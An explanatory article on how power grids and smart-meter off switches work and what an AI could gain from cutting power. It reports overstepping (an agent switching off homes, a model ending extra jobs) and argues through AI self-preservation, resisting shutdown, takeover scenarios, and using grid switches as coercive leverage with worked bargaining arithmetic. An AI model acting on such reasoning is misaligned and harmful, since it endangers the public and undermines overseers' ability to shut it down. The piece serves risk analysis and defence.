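# AI attacks on power grids: what an AI would gain, and how smart-meter controls limit the threat

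## How a power grid stays in balance and who can switch it off

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that brings electricity to homes and businesses. Computers run much of it, and anyone who controls the right ones can cut the supply to many people at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be involved in three ways. Human attackers can use an AI system as a tool. An AI system that a company uses can go beyond its task and cut people off, though nobody wanted that. And an AI system with aims of its own might cause a blackout to further them. The harm in each case would depend a good deal on the grid, which routinely survives sudden failures, and on who has access to its switches.

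### From the power station to the home

Power stations typically generate electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts, according to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction to the American grid by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Transformers near the station raise this to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for the long-distance lines, called the transmission system, because wires lose less energy as heat at higher voltages. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry a given amount of power, which cuts the loss to a quarter because the loss grows with the square of the current.

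Near a town, the power reaches a substation, a site with switches, circuit breakers and transformers that lower the voltage again. Local lines, called the distribution system, carry the power out from there. Each line has its own circuit breaker in the substation, according to CenterPoint Energy's guide *How electricity gets to you*. A last, small transformer lowers the voltage to the 120 and 240 volts that American homes use, and wires carry the power on to the customer's meter. Many homes now have a smart meter, which exchanges messages with the supplier and may contain a remote off switch that cuts the home's power on command. The commands come from the head-end, the central computer system that also collects the meters' readings.

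North America has four main grids, and FERC describes each as "essentially one large machine". The generators in each grid turn in step, so when a large one fails in Kentucky, the effect can be seen from Miami to Toronto.

### Why supply has to match demand

Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, though batteries are spreading fast, so power stations have to produce most electricity at the moment customers use it. Grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, shows whether supply matches demand. The current cycles 60 times a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the stations feed in, the difference comes from the spinning generators' motion, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

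Britain's system operator, NESO, has to keep the grid's frequency within 1% of 50 hertz and aims for less than half that deviation, as its *What is frequency?* explains. Larger swings make turbines vibrate, which can break them, so many generators disconnect themselves when the frequency leaves the safe range. This protects the generators but can make a supply shortage worse. The U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works*, a short guide for state and local officials, describes how generators dropping out reduces supply further, which lowers the frequency again and causes more generators to drop out.

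Engineers call such a chain of automatic disconnections a cascading failure. Overloaded lines can start one as easily as a falling frequency. *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids* (Subramaniam Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues, 2023) describes one that spread from Ohio on 14 August 2003 without any attack. Several power lines touched trees and switched off. A software bug had silenced the alarms in the local control room, so the operators did not know they had to act. More than 400 lines and 531 generating units shut down, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

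### What happens when the balance fails

Inertia, the energy stored in the spinning generators, acts first, without anyone switching it on. When a power station fails, the remaining generators turn some of their motion into electricity, and their weight keeps them from slowing abruptly. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a grid with about as much demand as Florida that loses one of its thirty equal generators. Inertia alone gives that grid about two seconds before the frequency reaches the emergency threshold.

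Governors must start responding within those two seconds. A governor measures a generator's speed and lets in more steam or water when the speed drops, much like cruise control in a car. This only helps if the generator was running below full output, so operators keep some generators below their maximum. Slower reserves follow. The U.S. Department of Energy describes an American scheme in which some reserves must deliver within ten minutes and others within thirty.

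Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries complicate this, because they connect to the grid through electronics and provide no inertia of their own. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes a grid easier to disrupt. The same electronics can react much faster than a steam valve, and Denholm and colleagues argue that a grid which reacts faster needs less inertia. Britain is trying this at scale and has bought a service that responds within half a second. According to NESO's *Energy explained* (2026), it also has fifteen synchronous compensators, in effect giant electric flywheels, to supply inertia without burning gas. But FERC warns that a single fault is more likely to knock out many of these electronic sources together.

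A protective relay watches the voltage, current or frequency at one spot and opens a circuit breaker when the reading leaves safe limits. Relays are set to disconnect the smallest possible piece of the grid, and many reconnect it after a short delay in case the fault was brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch brushing the line. During a cascade, though, relays spread the failure, because each line they disconnect to prevent overheating leaves fewer lines to carry the load.

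If the frequency keeps falling, the last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In most of the United States, relays automatically begin disconnecting customers at 59.5 hertz and disconnect more in stages if the frequency continues to fall. Grid operators can also order load shedding. In February 2021, the Texas grid operator had utilities cut off customers in rotation over three days of extreme cold.

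Britain went through nearly the whole sequence in a few minutes on 9 August 2019, and National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) gives the operator's account. Lightning struck a line north of London at 4:52 pm, and the relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, as they should. But an offshore wind farm and a gas plant lost output at the same moment, and many small generators on local lines disconnected. The grid lost 1,481 megawatts in total, while the operator held 1,000 megawatts in reserve, as the rules required. The reserves still stopped the frequency's fall at 49.1 hertz, and it had begun to recover when another turbine at the gas plant failed. No reserve was left to replace it, and at 48.8 hertz relays cut off about 5% of the country's demand.

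The frequency was back at 50 hertz by 4:57. About 1.1 million customers had lost power for between 15 and 45 minutes. Some of the worst disruption came from equipment that never lost power. About sixty trains shut down because their own protection systems did not tolerate the low frequency, and half of them had to wait for a technician.

Load shedding is imprecise. The UK government's *GB Power System* (2019) notes that when the relays cut off 973 megawatts of demand that day, about 600 megawatts of small local generation also disconnected, some of it perhaps because it was on the lines the relays had opened. Losing that generation offset part of the benefit of cutting demand.

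Automatic load shedding is also designed for a shortage of power, whereas the problem in Spain on 28 April 2025 was high voltage. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, and operators have to control it locally. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes a cascade in which generators in Spain disconnected because the voltage was too high, and their disconnection pushed it higher. Spain separated from the French grid 24 seconds after the first large loss of generation. Automatic load shedding operated in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the blackout. Cutting off customers did not fix the high voltage and may have raised it further, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage.

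Operators plan for accidents using a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to be able to lose its most important single generator or line without overloading what remains. After such a loss, they have at most thirty minutes to get the grid ready for the next one. The rule works because independent failures seldom coincide. Subramaniam Rajkumar and colleagues point out that a cyberattack is different because an attacker can cause failures in several places at once. This seems to be the main reason a grid with an excellent record against storms might still do badly against an intelligent attacker.

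### Where supply can be cut, and by whom

There are five places from which a command can cut the supply, and the authority over them lies with different organisations.

| Place | What a command there can cut | Who normally holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Power station | The station's own output; customers notice only if reserves fall short | The company operating the station, within the grid operator's schedule |
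| Control centre | Lines and substations across a region | The grid operator; in the United States a reliability coordinator stands above the transmission operators and balancing authorities |
| Substation | A neighbourhood, a town or a large factory | The transmission operator or the local distribution company |
| Head-end | Any number of homes whose meters have a remote off switch | The company that runs the meters: usually the energy supplier in Britain and the local utility in the United States |
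| Device in the home | One home or one appliance | The customer, although the switch in the meter acts on commands from the head-end |

In the American system, a balancing authority keeps supply equal to demand in one area. It tells each utility how much load to shed, and the utility chooses and disconnects the circuits, normally sparing those that serve hospitals and water works. Britain divides the job in a similar way. The regional distribution companies decide in advance which lines the automatic scheme will open, and they must wait for the national operator's instruction before reconnecting them. A wrong order therefore takes effect only if people in a second organisation carry it out, and they may notice that it makes no sense.

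The head-end may have no second party checking its commands. One company runs it, and its commands can reach the switch in a customer's home without passing through the control centre or the substation. In the United States, the mandatory reliability standards that FERC approves apply to the bulk power system, meaning large generators and the transmission network, and the federal statute expressly excludes facilities used in local distribution. Those rules date from a time when nobody could switch a million smart meters together, which would affect the bulk system even though a single meter hardly matters to it.

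### Office systems and operational technology

Most of a utility's computers are office systems that handle email, payroll and bills. The rest are operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US government's standard guidance on the subject, applies the term to any programmable system that monitors or changes something in the physical world, from industrial controllers to door locks. In a grid, operational technology means the relays, the governors and the control-room software that opens and closes breakers.

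An intruder in the office system can steal data or stop the bills going out without causing a blackout. To cause one, the intruder usually has to get across into the operational technology. The two systems also have to be defended differently, because a company can shut down an infected laptop and restore it from a backup, but it cannot casually restart the controls of a running power station.

For many years, grid control systems had no outside connections. According to FERC, utilities have since connected them to their office networks and, through those, to the internet. Engineers can now monitor and control equipment remotely, but intruders can use the same connection to reach it. The head-end does both office and control work, since it collects meter readings for billing and can also open switches in people's homes. A company that protects it only as a billing system overlooks the risk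 that an intruder could use it to cut off customers' power.

### Three ways an AI could be involved

In an AI-assisted attack, people who want a blackout use an AI system to help cause it. The AI might find weaknesses in the utility's software or write the code that gets them in. The attackers start without authorised access, so the usual defences apply: keeping them out, detecting them early, and separating the office network from the grid controls. The AI provider can also refuse the request or close the account, unless the attackers run a copy on their own machines. Because people are behind the attack, governments can threaten them with prosecution or retaliation.

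An AI overreaches when it uses access that a utility gave it in a way the utility didn't intend. Suppose a utility asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, to reduce demand on a cold evening. The agent finds that the quickest way is to switch off forty thousand homes, and does so. A firewall wouldn't stop it, because the agent has a valid login and its commands are technically valid. The utility can reduce the risk by giving the agent no more access than the job needs, requiring a person's approval before any large disconnection, and capping the number of homes that can be switched off in an hour.

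A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If it came to want a blackout, it could combine the inside access of an overreaching agent with the persistence of a human attacker, and it might hide what it was doing. An agent that merely overreaches will probably stop when told to, and its account of its actions is worth reading, but neither is safe to assume of a misaligned AI. The checks on it therefore have to work without its cooperation, through monitoring it cannot edit and limits it cannot raise. The threat of prosecution would not deter it, though the prospect of being shut down by its developers might.

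Control room operators could find it hard to tell whether a burst of disconnection commands comes from a foreign intelligence service or a badly instructed AI agent, and they may have only seconds to respond. Defences that depend on knowing who is responsible will often come too late. A cap in the meter system on how many homes can lose power at once would apply regardless of who sent the commands.

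## What an AI could gain by cutting power

A blackout gives the attacker nothing to keep, so it usually serves a further aim. Some aims require an actual outage, while others require only the fear of one or would be better served by something quieter, such as theft or bribery. The kind of outage also matters. A total outage takes down a whole grid or region, a selective one cuts off chosen customers while the grid keeps running, and a threatened one may never happen. Soldiers, police and historians know the motives of human attackers well. Claims about an AI with its own aims rest mainly on argument, so the judgements here about what such an AI would do are reasoning, not findings.

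### When people want the blackout

In war, an attacker wants to stop the other side's factories, trains and radios, and a blackout stops some of them directly. A total outage does the most damage, but an army that hopes to hold the territory will want to use the grid later. The motive for such an attack is the army's, though an AI system might make the attack faster or larger.

In peacetime the gain is harder to see. In *Why would anyone want to bring down the US grid?*, Tom Alrich argues that only a state, or a terrorist group stronger than any now active, could attempt such an attack. He says the United States would treat it as an act of war, and the attacker would risk its own destruction just to damage the American economy. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, similarly says in Axios' *The Big One*, a set of February 2026 interviews with former officials and security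 experts, that the American response might not stay in cyberspace.

Alrich's argument is convincing for a surprise attack on the whole American grid. It is less convincing for a small outage of unclear origin, and weak once a war has begun. It also assumes that groups with nothing to lose lack the skill to attack, but capable AI systems could give them that skill. The people Axios interviewed disagree about how likely a very large attack is. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, is sure that one on an unprecedented scale will come, though he doesn't know when. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects attackers to focus on one industry or a few targets, because he thinks it makes no sense to use up their best tools on everything at once.

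A state that wants a concession, such as the end of sanctions, gains more from threatening a blackout than from causing one, since causing it would use up the threat and invite retaliation. Criminals who want a ransom need an outage they can end, because the victim would be paying to have power restored. They can also make money by stealing or locking a company's data, which is less likely to provoke a military response. An outage would get protesters the attention they want, but it would also anger the people whose support they need.

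### When nobody wants it

An overreaching agent, like the hypothetical one that switches off forty thousand homes to reduce demand, has no use for the outage itself but gives the harm too little weight while pursuing another task. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a small example from the testing of one of Anthropic's models. When asked to end one evaluation job, the model shut down more than one. Verma and Tkeshelashvili class this as reckless task completion and argue that control can fail without strong evidence of a coherent hidden goal.

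The agent may also doubt that the grid is real, which could make it more willing to cause an outage. The same model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural evaluation. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 point and counts the resulting outage as a loss of 5. If it is certain that the customers exist, it holds back. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the expected loss is half a point and it goes ahead. Real models don't do such sums explicitly, and suspicion can also make a model more cautious because it may expect someone to be checking its behaviour, so an operator can't count on either effect.

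In these cases, cutting power might well complete the agent's task, but the agent could also complete it by asking a supervisor first or paying customers to use less. The agent isn't choosing victims, so the number of people who lose power depends on how much access it has. Asking why an AI would want a blackout, as sceptics do, doesn't help here, and neither does deterrence.

Nakasone raises the possibility that a state that has already broken into critical systems could lose control of an AI agent it was using there and accidentally cause an outage. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

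### The argument from instrumental goals

The argument that an AI might cut power for its own purposes starts from instrumental goals, which an AI pursues because they help with many other aims. The AI doesn't have to hate people or feel anything at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that words like "ambition" and "resentment" can make the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility. Here, saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it reliably picks actions that bring it about.

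Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers take great care. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so it would give a very low rating to any action that lets people switch it off. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) predicted that such a robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself. It would also gather space, time, matter and "free energy" (energy available to do work), because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

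Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that a robot whose only goal is to play chess would have a reason to kill an engineer it expected to keep trying to unplug it, since nothing in that goal counts against murder. This is his answer to the engineers who often say they can always unplug the machine. But he defines such drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, so his prediction is about systems whose designers did not include anything to contradict them.

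*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is one such means. If an agent has a goal for the future and could help achieve it by still existing then, it has a reason to survive, whether or not it cares about its own existence. Bostrom dislikes calling this a "drive" because an agent can have a reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it, just as most people file their tax returns only to avoid trouble.

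The pursuit of survival and resources can easily lead to conflict. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of building a machine far more intelligent than people. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this line in order to dispute it. Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument centres on power, meaning control over events. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) quotes him as saying that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

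Carlsmith's argument, however, applies only to highly capable systems that plan, whose objectives conflict with human interests and whose best strategies involve more control over their surroundings. It doesn't imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom tells readers to be humble about what a superintelligence would want, yet is fairly confident about the means it would choose. Gallow asks what anyone could predict about an agent whose desires are completely unknown.

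Bostrom thinks an AI's instrumental goals are predictable but its specific actions are not, because a very intelligent agent might find routes to those goals that nobody else has thought of. So even if his thesis is right and an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown, we would need a further argument about grids to show that it also has a reason to cause a blackout.

### Whether to destroy a grid or control it

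An AI of this kind would have reasons both to cut power and to preserve it. A blackout would weaken the people who might shut it down, because they depend on electricity. But the AI's computers run on electricity too, and energy is among the first things on Omohundro's list. Destroying the grid would deprive the AI of a power source it couldn't put back to use. If it controlled the grid instead, it could cut those people's power while keeping its own, and it could still destroy the grid later. Keeping one's options open is itself on the usual list of instrumental goals. The general argument therefore supports taking control of a grid much more strongly than it supports destroying one.

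Thompson reaches a similar conclusion through economics. He assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and faces no rival. Such an AI still has a stake in what people produce, because it can take more when they produce more. If it is patient enough, it will behave like a rational autocrat, who taxes his subjects heavily but doesn't ruin them. Suppose, for illustration, that ruining the economy, as a nationwide blackout clearly would, yields 100 units once, while restrained taking yields 30 units now and in every later year. If the AI values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, restraint is worth 30/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 100 when *d* is above 0.7.

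In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't move to a rival's territory, and the AI is short-sighted. One punishment he lists is capping the AI's electricity, so an AI that controlled the grid would also deprive people of one way to punish it.

Thompson's patient autocrat still needs its subjects, but it might one day stop needing them. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this with a number θ, the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without human help. If people must receive a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that fifth also keeps their labour and institutions going, an AI that doesn't care about people is left with four-fifths of full output. It therefore gains from this arrangement only while θ is below 0.8. An AI that could produce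 90% alone would do better by taking everything.

At about the same point, the AI would no longer have a reason to keep the grid running for human customers. Even then, an AI that can supply itself has no obvious need to cut anyone's power. Mohseni reports a reply by Barnett (2024) that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That seems right if people leave the AI alone and have nothing it wants, but neither condition seems safe to assume.

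An AI and humanity could also end up in a fight that neither wants. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides could have shared, so some bargain is always better for both than fighting. Bargaining can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if one is growing stronger and can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Goldstein expects both problems to be severe between people and AI. He says his model applies to AI of roughly human-level power, but not to an AI so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

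*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how people and an AI could both be tempted to strike first, people because they fear the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI because it expects them to shut it down before it can. This is the strongest reason for an AI to attack a grid it would otherwise prefer to keep running. It applies only if the AI is strong enough to benefit from the attack but still weak enough to fear how people would respond.

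### What an outage could do for a misaligned AI

An AI might cut power to delay its own shutdown, the motive closest to that of Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist being turned off. An outage would help little, since it might distract the developers for only a few hours. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could more easily spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running, and either would protect it for longer. Bostrom writes that the survival of one particular copy may hardly matter for software that can copy itself.

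A blackout could even bring the AI's shutdown forward. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation RAND, reports on four exercises in which officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Isolating data centres that might be compromised was one of the few steps the players would take regardless of who was responsible.

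An outage might hamper investigators. In the same exercises, the players' plans depended on whom they blamed. An attack by China called for military readiness against China, while an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China. An AI could therefore gain time from confusion about who was responsible. But the players were confused because they couldn't tell who was behind the attack, and an AI could hide its traces without cutting power. An outage would also prompt an investigation that might not otherwise have happened. RAND invented the scenario, so it is evidence about how officials might react, not about what an AI would do.

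Cutting power is better suited to coercing a government. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might break into critical systems for "bargaining leverage", though they mention stealing sensitive information as another way to get it. But the government can only give in if it knows what the AI wants. In RAND's game, the rogue agents never communicated, so the players asked for a psychological analysis of the AI's intentions.

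The last possible motive is to weaken people's ability to resist a takeover. Holden Karnofsky's widely read Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* examines whether AIs could take over, leaving aside why they would want to. Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. His argument doesn't rely on superintelligence, or on the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom described in 2014, such as hacking software all over the world.

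In his scenario, these AIs mostly behave well while they wait. They recruit human allies, earn money and acquire servers that nobody can switch off. They might infiltrate computer systems thoroughly enough to disable or control most other people's equipment, but only near the end. He compares them to a revolutionary movement that avoids isolated, doomed attacks, and an early blackout would be that kind of attack.

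*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a similarly patient AI in one of its two endings. According to a summary in Knowt's study notes, the misaligned system schemes cautiously, aligns its successor to itself and releases a biological weapon in 2030. That summary doesn't include a blackout. The scenario is one imagined future, though its authors aimed for predictive accuracy. It suggests that people who take AI takeover seriously don't see a blackout as the obvious first move.

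An AI with competitors has less to gain by waiting. In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two rivals that are only a month behind. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it soon might accept a riskier plan. Even so, a general blackout would make sense only if the AI had its own power supply and no longer needed the human economy.

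The table compares the motives. Its entries are judgements, and someone who gives more weight to Goldstein's argument about failed bargains than to Thompson's about a patient autocrat would change several of them.

| Aim | Would an outage achieve it? | Would a quieter act serve better? | Outage that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a war | Partly, alongside other attacks | Sometimes, such as spying | Total or selective, depending on whether the attacker wants the grid afterwards |
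| A state's political demands | Seldom | Often | Threatened |
| Ransom | Only if the criminals can end it | Usually, such as data theft | Threatened or selective |
| Protest | It brings attention but little sympathy | Usually | Selective, if any |
| Finishing an assigned task | Sometimes | Nearly always, such as asking first | None; the agent's access sets the size |
| Delaying the AI's shutdown | Briefly at best | Yes, such as copying itself | None |
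| Hampering investigators | Briefly, and it attracts more of them | Yes, such as hiding its traces | None |
| An AI's demands on a government | Only if it states them | Perhaps, such as blackmail | Threatened |
| Weakening resistance to a takeover | Possibly, at a late stage | Yes, while the AI still needs people | Selective; total only if the AI has its own supply |

### Why a threat needs harm that can be withheld

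In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force succeeds when someone uses it, as when an army takes a hill. The power to hurt works best "when held in reserve", because the victim gives in to avoid harm that is still to come.

A threat therefore includes a promise, because the victim has to believe that harm will follow if it refuses and won't follow if it complies. Destroying equipment weakens that promise. A burnt-out transformer stays burnt out whatever the government decides, so giving in brings no relief to the customers it served. The attacker can still threaten to destroy more transformers, which would be the "more damage to come" in Schelling's phrase, but each one it destroys leaves it with less to bargain with.

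Remote off switches in smart meters are different because they can also restore power. Someone who controlled them could cut off a few homes as proof, reconnect them when the government complied, and cut them off again if it went back on its word. The attacker could raise or lower the pressure gradually, and the grid would remain usable for everyone, including an AI that needed it. On this reasoning, control of individual switches gives more leverage than the ability to wreck equipment. No known case tests this for an AI. Switching too many homes at once could also unbalance the grid and cause an outage that the attacker might not be able to simply reverse.

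A threat can change the terms of a deal even if nobody carries it out. In the bargaining theory that Mohseni uses, each side's share depends on what it would have if talks failed. Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide. Without a deal, people would get 60, the AI would get 20, and the remaining 20 would be lost. If they bargain as equals and split those 20 units equally, people get 70 and the AI gets 30.

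Now suppose the AI controls switches that would cost people another 20 units if talks failed. People's fallback drops to 40, so a deal now saves 40 units, and people get 60 while the AI gets 40. The AI is 10 units better off without cutting anyone's power. But if the same outage would also cost the AI 20 units, its fallback drops to zero and the split returns to 70 for people and 30 for the AI. In this example, an outage that hurt both sides equally would give the AI no leverage, which is another reason for an AI to prefer selective control to a general blackout.

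A threat is also hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the AI too. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, mentions that an AI could get around this by changing its own goals to value retribution even when this harmed it, and then showing the other side the change. That could make the threat credible if people could verify the change, but this would be hard today because nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its inner workings.

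The promise to stop is even harder to make believable. If the AI is growing more capable, a government has reason to expect a larger demand next year, and so has less reason to meet this one. This is Goldstein's problem of shifting power again, and here it weakens the AI's position. By making the threat, the AI also reveals to the utility that someone else can operate its switches. The AI's leverage then lasts only until engineers regain control of the switches or disable remote disconnection.

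## What a blackout would cost the AI itself

An AI that caused a blackout could cut off power to its own computers. The risk would depend on where the computers were, what backup power they had and how long the outage lasted. A large AI system could probably get through an hour without the grid fairly easily. After a month, it would be running at a fraction of its former size unless it had copies elsewhere.

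### What a large AI system runs on

The largest AI data centre operating is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In September the largest was Colossus 2, xAI's site near Memphis, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking could be wrong. The figures also leave out cooling. Adding Epoch AI's usual allowance for an Amazon site would bring New Carlisle's peak demand to about 1,240 megawatts.

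Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. In Microsoft's newest AI data centres, a rack of up to 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as ninety plug-in heaters. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how pumps push liquid past the chips and a chiller plant cools it again. The same liquid circulates for six years or more, so a failure of the local water supply would do little harm at first. But if the pumps stopped, the chips would have to shut down within minutes to avoid overheating.

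The system also needs fibre links to its users and other sites, technicians to replace failed parts, and a supply of new chips. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists energy, communications, water, transport and finance among the outside services that AI depends on. Most of those services need electricity too.

Data centres have traditionally used batteries and diesel generators for backup power. The batteries take over at once and last for minutes, long enough for the generators to start. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) lists up to 48 hours' worth of fuel stored on site. Most operators still rely on diesel, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026).

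Some of the newest AI sites have less protection from outages. Microsoft chose a site near Atlanta where the grid is very reliable and, to save money and time, left out the generators and battery backup for the AI chips. It expects power to be available 99.99% of the time, or all but about 53 minutes a year. The site is large, with computers that Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts at 321 megawatts.

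### One hour, three days and a month

In a one-hour regional outage, a site like Atlanta would stop almost immediately. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so they would lose the hour of the outage, the work since the last save and the time it takes to restart. A site with batteries and generators should keep running if the generators start in time, which they don't always do. A paper by the equipment maker ABB describes a storm in which an Amazon data centre's batteries ran down after about seven minutes, and the generators took another ten minutes to stabilise. Customers, including Netflix, lost service. The generators then ran the site for more than 30 hours without trouble.

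A three-day outage would outlast the 48 hours of fuel. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* argues that it is nearly impossible to refuel a 500-megawatt data centre by truck during a long outage. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the arithmetic supports it. Large diesel generators typically burn about 70 US gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a site of that size would need about 840,000 gallons a day, or roughly one tanker every fifteen minutes. Fuel depots need electricity to run their pumps, and hospitals, water works and telephone companies would want the same diesel. The relay stations along the fibre routes have batteries and their own generators, and those generators would also need refuelling.

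The operator could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of the chips. At a tenth of the site's normal load, a 48-hour supply would last about twenty days. A three-day outage would therefore reduce the AI's computing power but needn't shut it down, if someone at the site decided early enough what to keep running.

In a month-long blackout, the main problems would be keeping equipment running and getting staff to the site. Microsoft's backup generators normally run for less than three hours a year, but they would have to run for 720 hours. Even in normal times, rapid swings in AI chips' power demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than expected, according to The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026). Spare parts would have to come from outside the region, and technicians might well stay with their families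 if there were no running water or open shops. Chip factories elsewhere would keep working, so the AI could recover later. But a month-long blackout across a country that makes the chips, or the machines used to make them, would hurt AI systems everywhere.

An AI could switch off a million homes through their smart meters without losing its own power, because large data centres typically draw electricity from high-voltage lines through their own substations. The outcomes above, which assume that the data centre loses grid power, would then not apply. The AI would be at risk only if the sudden drop in demand destabilised the wider grid, or if its technicians' homes were among those it cut off.

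A power shortage is more dangerous for the AI. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that new customers in Texas that need 75 megawatts or more must install shutoff equipment, and that utilities may disconnect them during load shedding. An attack on power stations there could lead the grid operator to cut off the AI's data centre to keep homes supplied.

### What would make an AI less dependent

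Many companies are building their own power stations next to their data centres. Michael Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 59 such projects in the United States, with about 90 gigawatts of planned capacity. Only about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, three-quarters of that at xAI's two Colossus sites. Worldwide, Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 2 gigawatts of gas generation running and 114 planned. Some sites will have no grid connection at first. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes an OpenAI campus in Texas that will run its 1.4 gigawatts of computers on more than five hundred gas engines.

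Such a site could run through a regional blackout, but only while gas kept arriving, and some of the compressors that push gas through pipelines run on electricity. A company that owns the engines also still depends on others to supply the gas and permit the pipeline. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle, and Thomas expects that project to miss its 2027 target.

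Copies in other regions are better protection. A trained model is a set of files, and any data centre with enough suitable chips can run it. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites with a dedicated fibre network so that they can share work. They would survive most regional outages, but both are on North America's eastern grid and could fail if that whole grid collapsed. A copy on another continent would be safer. Each site that lost power would still reduce the AI's computing capacity, and a stored copy does nothing until it has chips to run on.

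Small models can run on ordinary computers, and there are too many of those for anyone to unplug them all. But small models are less capable than large ones, and a thousand home computers connected over the internet are slower than a thousand chips in one building. Home computers also get their power through household meters, so an AI spread across them would lose more from a mass disconnection of homes than an AI in a data centre would.

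To end its dependence on people, an AI would need robots more than anything else. They would have to replace failed chips, repair generators, lay cable, drive fuel trucks and eventually run the factories that make chips and more robots. No robots can do all that today. Until some can, even an AI that doesn't care about people has a reason, under Mohseni's model, to keep the human economy supplied with power.

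### Pulling the plug on an AI

People could also use an AI's dependence on electricity to stop it. If the AI is running in a known building, the quickest way is for the company that runs the building to shut it down. If the company refuses or has lost control, a government might want to cut the electricity instead.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut an AI's power quickly. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, because a weaker system wouldn't justify one and a stronger system might already have spread. Even in that middle case, they expect a dispute with an unwilling company to end up in court, and they call a cut from the grid "at best a weak backstop". Officials might not know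 where the AI was running, and backup power might keep it going, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

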